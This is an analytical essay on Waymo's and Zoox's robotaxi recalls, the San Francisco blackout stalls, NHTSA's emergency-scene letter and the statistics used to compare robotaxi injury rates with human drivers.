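On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix ran into a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, while the tow truck drove straight ahead in a turn lane. Waymo's software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the fault affected 444 cars and that the company had installed new software in all of them between December 20 and January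 12.

Of all Waymo's recalls, this one fits the heavy-tail argument best. Tow trucks and pickups are ordinary, but the software had probably never handled them in this arrangement. The second collision also shows that it is optimistic to assume engineers fix each hazard as soon as it appears. The first car received the corrected software nine days later, and until then every Waymo car on the road had the same weakness.

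A Waymo car's collision with a wooden utility pole in May 2024 is a weaker example of a new problem. The car, which had no passengers, was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four conditions had to coincide: the pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge around it; the software had given it a low "damage score"; it was in the car's intended path; and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around. Waymo had 672 cars with the fault, and it corrected the software and the map by June 6, about two weeks after the crash. The combination may have been rare, but a pole beside an alley is a familiar object, and one of the four conditions involved a gap in Waymo's own map.

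Waymo's cars had repeatedly hit gates and chains before the company recalled 1,212 vehicles over the problem. NHTSA had cited seven collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo disclosed nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was injured. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or how it responded after detecting them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo stated that it had already identified the problem and was working on software updates when the investigation began in May 2024. It finished installing the main fix that December, two years after the first collision on NHTSA's list. The delay cannot be blamed on lack of exposure to such barriers.

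Waymo's flood recall of 2026 covered 3,791 cars. Waymo told NHTSA that the car in San Antonio, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, had detected water that might be too deep to cross but still drove on. The cause was therefore at least partly in how the car responded to what it detected. Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* quotes a news report that this was the second recent case of a Waymo car struggling with flooding in San Antonio. Koopman had already listed flooded roads among robotaxis' known problems when Waymo had only about 1,000 cars.

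A Waymo spokesperson said the flooding problem was specific to faster roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). This fits the idea that a new type of road can make an old hazard worse. By May 11, Waymo had narrowed the operating domain but was still developing the final remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

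Koopman is right that the list of problems kept changing as the fleet grew from 444 cars to 3,791. But only the towed truck was clearly a new kind of event. The gates and floods were known problems that Waymo had not yet solved, and the police hand signals behind one of the November 2026 recalls, which Rivers reported, were not new either. Recalls are a poor sample of surprises, though, because nobody files a report when a car meets something strange and handles it. Four recalls therefore can't show how heavy the tail is, but they do show that the known problems are far from solved.

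### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes asked remote assistance staff to confirm that it was safe to go. As the blackout went on, requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited at intersections.

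Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops, according to company figures in The Voice of San Francisco. Each stop lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the company's figures imply that some cars stopped more than once. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and one stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

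Dark traffic lights and power cuts were both familiar events. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, more cars sent requests at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", apparently rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Such a system can fail abruptly as the fleet grows. Suppose that all 70 or so of Waymo's remote assistants on duty were free to help San Francisco, that each answer took two minutes, and that every car needed help after every ten minutes of driving. The staff could answer 35 requests a minute. With 400 cars, they would just keep up, and each car would stop for about two minutes per request. With 800 cars, the queue would grow until about 450 cars were stopped at once, each for about 13 minutes. The rates are invented, but they show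 how doubling a fleet can make delays about six times as long without any change in the cars.

The heavy-tail formula does not account for this danger because it treats encounters as independent. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, warned about the "correlated activation of edge cases", in which one cause sets off many edge cases at once. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first.

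Waymo responded by adding a way to alert its fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark intersections without requesting remote assistance. This removes the bottleneck for blackouts, but not for other events that cause hundreds of cars to request assistance at once.

### Coping with the unknown, and when stopping is dangerous

Many engineers think that counting unseen hazards overlooks drivers' ability to handle situations they have never met. A driver can avoid a sofa on a freeway, for example, without having seen one there before. In an interview with Tech Brew (2026), the self-driving specialist Olson pointed out that people can reason through unfamiliar situations after about six hours of driver's education. Liu and Feng similarly observe that people usually learn to drive in under 100 hours.

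If each fix in World B also covered 1,000 related kinds of hazard, its million kinds would form 1,000 groups, and a car would meet each group once per million miles. World B would then be the same as World A, and 10 million miles would be enough to clear its hazards. The number of kinds therefore depends partly on the software. A system that learns to avoid any large object in its lane faces far fewer surprises than one that has to learn about sofas, mattresses and ladders separately.

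Better general reasoning is a serious answer to the heavy tail of rare events, and Waymo is trying it with a model trained using Gemini. Koopman doubts this will be enough, because small differences in context can reverse the right action, as with the two stop signs. The flood is an awkward case for both sides because the car recognised the hazard but still did not respond sensibly. Better recognition of rare objects would not obviously have helped.

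Companies also argue that a car does not need to understand a hazard if it can detect its own uncertainty, stop safely and request help from a person. Koopman accepts this in principle and considers remote assistance essential to today's robotaxis. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and learned models tend to be overconfident in the situations least familiar to them. The remote assistant then has to understand the scene, which can take tens of seconds, and needs the time and authority to resolve it. Assistants also make mistakes that the car cannot catch. If the software is uncertain whether a light is red and the assistant wrongly answers that it is green, the car has little basis for rejecting the answer.

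Stopping allows time for all this only if the car stops somewhere safe. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip, and Smith has campaigned for the industry's standard to set minimum requirements for that state. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably be ranked at a lower level of automation.

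A driver going 65 mph on a freeway will reach a stopped car 500 feet ahead in about five seconds. In a flood, a car may already be in the water by the time it stops, and even if it stops in time, it may need to back away as the water rises. Near a fire, a stationary car can block the road that firefighters need. Koopman describes a Waymo car with a passenger aboard that could not handle a road closure caused by a grass fire in the Bay Area, so a police officer had to get in and move it. At an intersection where the traffic lights are out, dozens of stalled cars can bring traffic to a standstill, though a single one would only be a nuisance.

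Koopman therefore wants companies to plan ahead for disruptions that affect the whole fleet. After the blackout, he said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile networks. Smith notes that without communications the cars could get no remote help and would have to get out of the way by themselves.

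## The view that these were ordinary road conditions

Every city has roadworks, school buses and fires, while few have a serious earthquake in any given year. Some critics therefore argue that a closed lane should not be called an "edge case", and that a lack of data is a poor excuse for driving into one.

Learner drivers study all of this before they take a test. State handbooks explain when to stop for a school bus, and that a police officer's signal overrides a traffic light. For roadworks, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the federal standard for signs and road markings, has a formula for closing a lane on a fast road. The length in feet of the line of cones that moves traffic out of the lane should equal the lane's width in feet multiplied by the speed in miles per hour. For a 12-foot lane at 65 mph, the line should be 780 feet long, which takes at least 13 cones because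 they should stand no more than 65 feet apart. Crews do not always follow the manual, and passing cars knock cones over, but an engineer can still look up what a lane closure should look like before a car encounters one.

### The regulator's letter

Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, backed this view in a letter that NHTSA (2026) sent to the developers of driverless cars on July 8. "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" he wrote, and he called the inability to deal with them a "functional insufficiency". He described "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. He noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can be fined or even jailed.

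He did not name a company, but Axios (2026) took his target to be Waymo. While picking up a passenger, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

Morrison did not say how many incidents there were or estimate how many emergency scenes the cars had passed without trouble. Fires and crashes clearly happen every day in a large city, but without those figures readers cannot tell whether the cars fail at one scene in ten or one in a thousand.

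The letter had no legal force either. As Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) pointed out, Morrison set no performance standard and told developers to bring their solutions to meetings, which NHTSA would schedule by the end of July. It is not clear what the companies proposed there. On July 30, NHTSA announced a package meant mainly to speed up deployment. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), it included the first commercial exemption for robotaxis. The exemption went to Zoox, which had recalled its cars over a fire scene three weeks earlier, and allows the company to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

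NHTSA also promised its first new guidance for developers since 2017, with emergency crews among the topics. It plans to release drafts one chapter at a time and take comments for a year, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reported that the agency had scheduled a workshop for December 1 and 2 that would cover the status of the guidance.

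Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill that builds on Morrison's letter. It would require companies to run a 24-hour emergency hotline that responds within 30 seconds. Authorities could order robotaxis to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum performance standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews. California has already passed its own law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30. It provides for local technicians to attend incidents in person and for local penalties when a car blocks an emergency operation, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Most of the law does not take effect until July 2028.

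Many of these measures would keep cars away from emergencies or get them out afterwards, but would not make the software better at recognising one. An order to avoid an area helps during a wildfire, but a robotaxi may reach a burning building before anyone can send one. The performance standards in Mullin's bill would go further, but they depend on Morrison being right, because a regulator can write a test only for a situation it can describe beforehand.

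### When every part works and the car still fails

Morrison did not define "functional insufficiency" or cite a source for it. The term has a precise meaning in ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the safety of the intended functionality. That standard covers the dangers that remain when every part works as designed, while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a lidar unit that stops working or a program that violates its specification.

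A functional insufficiency can be a flaw in the specification, if engineers left out or misjudged what the car should do in some situation. It can also be a limit on performance, such as a camera that cannot see through thick smoke. The weakness may do no harm for years, until some feature of the scene, such as the smoke, turns it into dangerous behaviour. The standard's term for such a feature is a "triggering condition".

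Waymo's flood recall fits this description well because the sensors worked but the cars responded wrongly to deep water. The school-bus recall also fits, because trying not to hold up buses is usually sensible but is dangerous when children are crossing.

An unknown hazard is one whose triggering condition nobody has identified yet. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and it calls for companies to reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A functional insufficiency can cause either kind of hazard. Waymo's collisions with the towed pickup probably also involved a functional insufficiency, since Waymo reported no broken part, but few engineers would have thought to test for a pickup towed that way.

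Morrison's argument that the companies should have expected these failures depends on his claim that emergency scenes are common. His technical term is not enough, because someone could agree that the design was inadequate and still think the triggering condition was obscure.

The distinction also affects what a company can do. A mechanic can replace a dead lidar unit, but the company can't address an unknown hazard until it turns up on the road or in testing. When the company already knows the triggering condition, it can redesign the software, narrow the operational design domain, or deliberately gather data. Waymo, for example, can hire a school bus and film it on a closed track instead of waiting to encounter one.

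### How often a fleet meets a school bus

About half a million school buses run in the United States on a school day. If each makes 20 stops a day with its red lights flashing, and one car on average has to wait each time, that makes 1.8 billion encounters over a 180-day school year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so a car would meet a stopped school bus roughly once every 1,800 miles.

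Waymo's fleet was covering 2 million miles a week in mid-2025, according to The Robot Report. At this rate, its cars would have met about 1,100 stopped school buses a week, averaged over the year. By the end of September 2025, after 127 million driverless miles, they would have met about 70,000. This estimate relies on guesses about the number of stops and waiting cars, and it may be too high because robotaxis do much of their driving in the evening and in city centres, when and where school buses are scarce. Even if it is ten times too high, Waymo's cars would still have met about 7,000 stopped buses by the month the fault appeared.

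Roadworks are at least as familiar. The Federal Highway Administration estimated from a survey of the summer of 2001 that about one in every 100 miles driven on the country's main highways passed through an active work zone. The figure is old, but nothing suggests that roadworks have become rare since. At that rate, a fleet that drives 100,000 freeway miles would drive about 1,000 of them through roadworks.

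Given these numbers, it is hard to attribute the failures to a lack of exposure to school buses or cones in general. But the numbers do not measure how often a car meets the particular arrangement it fails to handle.

### A fire scene and a hidden police officer

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas came upon heavy smoke that hid a fire scene. The fire crew had not yet put out cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and the crew placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

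Zoox told NHTSA about the event on June 25. It searched its records for similar events and found none. Its safety committee decided on a recall on July 7, and Zoox filed the report on July 8, the date of Morrison's letter. The recall covered all 105 cars running the software, which "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Zoox first tightened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released new software to the whole fleet on July 15. It sent NHTSA an amended report the next day.

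Zoox could fairly call this combination unusual, since smoke hid the fire crew and the cones that might have warned the car were not there yet. But a driver can slow down for smoke without knowing what is behind it. A car that treats any stretch of road it cannot see as unsafe would be ready for smoke, fog and dust, even if it had never encountered a fire.

A single event in a small fleet is also weak evidence that such events are rare. If a fleet of 105 cars met such a scene once every six months, a fleet of 4,488, the size of Waymo's in November, would meet one about every four days.

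Waymo's recall 26E087 began with a collision on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports Waymo's account to NHTSA. An officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then came between the car and the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

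TecnoAndroid concluded that the software had kept no memory of the officer's gesture. The software may instead have stored the gesture but wrongly treated the order as no longer in force. Either way, it had no reliable rule that an order to stop applies until the officer withdraws it. The car had recognised the signal and obeyed it, so the problem was not that it had seen too few police officers to recognise one.

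Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) includes Waymo's report on what is probably the same collision, although the public copy hides the exact day. According to Waymo, the crash happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m. The other driver had entered the intersection at an officer's direction, and the Waymo car slowed to give way before the two collided. The report gives a speed of 8 mph. Nobody was hurt, but both cars were towed.

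Waymo marked the crash as within the operational design domain, which means it regarded an intersection under police control as somewhere its car should be able to drive. In the narrative, Waymo wrote that the car had stopped and then proceeded after cross traffic cleared, but did not mention an officer telling it to stop. From that account alone, a reader could have taken the crash for an ordinary low-speed collision.

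Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September, four months after the crash. It finished on November 6, according to The Straits Times, and filed the recall on November 19. TecnoAndroid reports that the case emerged so late partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how the cars should handle hand signals.

This failure is harder to excuse as a rare variant than the one in Las Vegas, because an officer directing traffic often stands in the middle of the intersection, where any passing truck can block a waiting driver's view. The other vehicle and the large obstruction may have been bad luck. But if losing sight of the officer was enough to make the car move, Waymo's cars may have set off too early at other intersections without hitting anything, and those errors would not appear in crash reports.

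### A common scene with a rare twist

Defenders of the companies can accept that roadworks and school buses are common and still say that the cars fail only in unusual versions of them. Waymo said the closed-lane failures behind its November recall happened in unusual circumstances. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, agrees that police officers directing traffic are not all that uncommon, but sees endless complications. For instance, the person waving may not be an officer, or an officer may send the car towards a highway it is not allowed to use. Hogan expects companies to solve such cases as they arise, much as human drivers do.

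People evidently do not need to have met every kind of road event to respond sensibly. Before moving to California, Hogan had not heard of a traffic break, in which police weave across the lanes to slow everyone down. The first one was confusing, but Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the police. In contrast, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that a Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break in November.

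The estimate for school buses partly supports the defence. If the cars failed at only one stopped bus in 10,000, and met one every 1,800 miles, they would fail once every 18 million miles, or about seven times in Waymo's first 127 million miles. Seven failures among 70,000 stops are not much to train on, and a test of a few hundred ordinary stops would probably miss the problem. But a company that reviews its fleet's driving every week would have had seven chances to notice it.

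A failure also looks rarer when it is described in more detail. Police officers often direct traffic, but it is much less common for a truck to hide an officer for three seconds while a car approaches from behind an obstruction. Adding the weather and the colour of the truck could make the event unique. A critic can also make any failure sound routine by leaving out the details. Settling the argument requires identifying which details caused the car to fail.

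Waymo could test how rare the failure behind the hand-signal crash was by running the old software through variations of the scene, on a track or in simulation. An actor playing an officer would signal the car to stop, and a van would pass between them. If the car moved only when a large obstruction also hid the approaching vehicle, Waymo would have good evidence that the failing variant was rare. If it moved whenever the van hid the officer, the critics would be right, because any engineer could have written that test before the cars went into service.

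Companies could publish how many school buses and construction zones their cars encounter, how many of those encounters go wrong, and the circumstances of each failure. Their case would be strongest if the failures shared some unusual feature and the cars handled similar situations that lacked it. Failures at ordinary stops, in daylight and with a clear view of the bus, would support Morrison's side. The Austin school district's repeated complaints suggest that at least some failures were of this kind, but the complaints cover only the buses that Waymo's cars passed, and the district cannot count the buses for which the cars stopped correctly.

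## The view that crash rates matter more than violations

Waymo and its defenders argue that regulators should judge a fleet mainly by how often its crashes injure people, per mile, compared with human drivers on the same streets. A car that drives past a stopped school bus breaks the law, but usually nobody gets hurt. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into roadworks by mistake, and most of those mistakes go unrecorded. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices. He wants consistent data from millions of miles to decide the matter, "not … overreactions caused by a single viral video," Smart Cities Dive reported.

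On this view, a recall without a collision is a good sign, because the company found a fault and acted before anyone was hurt. Engadget reports that Waymo has described its recalls as notices that it intends to fix the software. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents that led to its November 2026 freeway recall. The recall over police hand signals fits the argument less well because it followed a crash.

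Defenders also argue that taking robotaxis off the road could make roads less safe. Early in 2026, when its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that estimate is right and riders went back to cars driven by people, stopping the whole fleet over harmless violations could cause more injuries than it prevented.

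### Waymo's injury figures

The figure in the news in June 2026 was that Waymo had 92 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. It covered 170 million driverless miles. Later that month Waymo put the reduction at 94 percent after 220 million miles, and on September 24 Waymo raised it to 95 percent after 271.3 million. The company's published rates and percentages imply roughly these totals:

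| Type of crash, through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

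Three serious crashes are too few to give a precise percentage. If the expected total of 58 is correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 percent, so the rise from 92 to 95 percent could easily be chance. The latest count may also go up, because Waymo counts a serious injury only when a police report confirms it and lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report. The estimate for all injuries is much more precise, with an interval of roughly 79 to 85 percent.

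Waymo includes every crash in these totals, whoever was at fault. Its cars avoid the most injury crashes at intersections, where people often misjudge a gap or run a light. They do least well in rear-end collisions, partly because even a careful driver has limited control over being hit from behind. These collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has barely changed as its fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier peer-reviewed studies led by Kusano, a Waymo safety researcher. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The second covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types, with the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo has since driven almost five times as far, and the overall reduction is 82 percent. The company has changed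 parts of its method, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign in them that injuries have become more common with scale.

### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. The human benchmark is 3.77 per million, so human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. Waymo's rate is 18 percent of the human rate, which gives the 82 percent reduction. Waymo's crashes are simply counted, but calculating the human benchmark requires several decisions, each of which can change the result.

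Waymo starts with police records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. The United States has about 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the lower number would make the company look much worse than it should.

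Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate because federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32 percent of these crashes to police. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 percent. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

The last adjustment is for location, because some streets are more dangerous than others. Suppose that human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, for an average of 3.2. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 6.2. If the fleet has 3 injury crashes per million miles, its rate is 52 percent lower than that benchmark, but only 6 percent lower than the unadjusted city average. Cities differ even more. On surface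 streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research reported in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026).

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. In an early study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that Uber drivers in San Francisco had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1. Waymo had driven only about a million miles there, so its rate was based on about 14 crashes, and it had to report even trivial contact. Still, professional drivers may be a harder standard than the general public, and Waymo says that nobody publishes the data needed to repeat the comparison properly.

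A benchmark of all drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, so critics would rather compare Waymo with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo makes that comparison in simulation, but no agency records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate their actual crash rate. The average driver is the right standard for estimating how many injuries a fleet prevents, though the attentive driver is closer to what most people mean by a good driver.

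### Checks by insurers

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent. They used this judgement about which robotaxi crashes were worth counting in place of Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes.

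Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 percent fewer, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. They also had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, almost exactly what Waymo itself found.

The estimates agree less closely in individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 for the wider urban area and did not adjust for where Waymo drives. They also left out Waymo's more trivial crashes. Waymo had 76 percent fewer injury crashes in the city by their numbers and 90 percent fewer by its own. The reduction there in police-reportable crashes of all kinds was only 35 percent. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than human drivers', but it was based on two crashes.

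Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. This cannot explain most of the gap, because Waymo also has far fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, and its airbags work even when the car is empty.

A second problem is that robotaxis also drive empty, so one may cover two miles to carry someone for one. If the 47.9 percent share of empty miles that Hubbard found in California applied to the whole fleet, and all of those miles were extra traffic, Waymo would have about 1.29 injury crashes per million miles with a rider, still about two-thirds below the human benchmark.

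Insurance claims are another measure, and they are closer to blame because people claim against a driver's liability insurance when they think that driver caused the damage. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with those of human drivers in the same postal areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, so it is less independent than the IIHS study, but the claims come from other people and their insurers.

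Together these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. Any plausible method shows a difference, though its size varies.

### Who keeps the records

The federal government requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and the IIHS researchers had to rely on it. Other companies publish little or nothing, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). David Harkey, the institute's president, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but thinks the reporting system is too poor to monitor a large expansion. Companies can also redact their crash descriptions, and some have redacted them entirely.

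Sceptics add that companies have an incentive to under-report. Waymo replies that it must report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, that NHTSA can punish omissions, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. This is a good answer for injuries, which usually have other witnesses and often a police report, but a weaker one for violations that only the car recorded.

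Defenders also cite a falling crash rate. According to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Its crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but its fleet was growing quickly. More than 80 percent of the county's crashes in 2026 caused no apparent injury.

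The real improvement is probably much smaller than tenfold. Until June 2025, companies had to report any property damage. Since then, they have generally had to report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, the robotaxi hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. Waymo (2025) expected the change to reduce reports, and stopped comparing its total crash rate with a human benchmark because of it. The 2023 figure also looks too high for the fleet as a whole. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, Teoh and colleagues counted 224 crashes for the entire industry that year. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 9 million miles in 2023, so even if every crash had been Waymo's, the rate would have been about 25 per million miles. The newspaper may have counted repeat reports or used only California's mileage.

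Injury crashes are a better guide to the trend because the reporting change does not affect them. Waymo's injury crash rate was 80 percent lower than that of human drivers in the first study and is 82 percent lower now, which suggests that its advantage has stayed about the same since 2023.

### Deaths and freeways

Waymo does not yet claim a statistically significant reduction in deaths. In the IIHS study, human drivers had one fatal crash for roughly every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have about one in the study's 50 million miles, so having none means little. Human drivers would have about six in 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, one of them after June 2026, and none apparently the Waymo's fault. With numbers this small, chance could account for the difference. When Waymo had a far smaller fleet and was giving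 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver.

The comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo publishes its mileage by city but not by type of road, and describes its freeway miles only as "limited". Roads & Bridges' *Waymo Expands Self-Driving Robotaxi Service to Highways in Three U.S. Cities* (2025) reports that the company had done "millions of miles" of highway testing when it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, but that figure is not a count of driverless miles. Waymo plans to publish a separate comparison for freeways once it has driven enough there.

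Until then, we can infer little from an excellent city record about safety on freeways, where California's ban applies and which Waymo's main evidence excludes. Combining city and freeway results would hide a problem. Suppose that Waymo drove 5 million freeway miles and had two injury crashes per million, twice an assumed human rate of one. That would add 10 crashes to its 182 and 5 to the human total of 1,023. The overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 percent, even though Waymo's freeway crash rate was double the human rate.

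### One fault in thousands of cars

Crash statistics usually assume that crashes are independent, meaning that one crash does not make another more likely. The intervals Waymo publishes use a Poisson distribution, which includes this assumption. It fits human drivers fairly well, because one driver who misreads a closed ramp in Phoenix does not make other drivers misread theirs. But robotaxis running the same software can all make the same mistake. Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that Waymo had five similar incidents at freeway closures in Phoenix on April 19, 2026, and that seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area on May 18.

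Nobody was likely to foresee such a fault from the injury rate. Waymo calculates that rate over all its driverless miles, including those driven with software it has long since replaced, because splitting the data by software version would leave too few crashes to compare. But the combined rate is a better measure of the fleet's past safety than of its safety after a recent update.

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's usual rate produces about three injury crashes. An update that doubled the danger would produce about five, but the fleet would have five or more in about one week out of seven even without the update, so Waymo would need several weeks of injuries to be confident that something was wrong. A worse fault would show up sooner, but it would do more damage first. If an update caused one serious-injury crash per 100,000 miles, the fleet would have 40 in a week, not far short of the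 55 that Waymo estimates it has avoided in its whole history.

Waymo can limit this danger by testing each release and by withdrawing cars quickly, as it did when it suspended freeway service. No one can take large numbers of careless human drivers off the road that quickly. These precautions may well be good enough, but showing that they are requires evidence other than the long-run average crash rate.

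### Warnings that come before harm

Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which count events that tend to precede harm. Injuries per mile is a lagging indicator. Near misses, minor bumps and traffic violations can be leading indicators, and they have the advantage of being common. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that it takes fewer miles to detect a change in minor collisions than in severe ones. Waymo had 6.1 million miles of driving with test operators at the time, enough to reveal moderate or large changes in minor collisions.

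Testers can also look for warning signs before a car carries passengers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system called Autoware in simulation and on a closed track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average person. Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi, so the result doesn't show how safe Waymo's cars are, but a regulator could use a similar test to learn something about a new fleet without waiting for an injury record.

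The main dispute is whether a violation near children or road workers is a warning of this kind. Zipper, a transport writer and author of *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), objects that robotaxis make mistakes no person would, such as driving into floodwater or through an active crime scene. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the important comparison is between how often robotaxis make such mistakes and how often people do something dangerous that a robotaxi would not. This is a fair challenge, because if strange mistakes regularly led to injuries, Waymo's totals would already include them, as they include the Santa Monica child.

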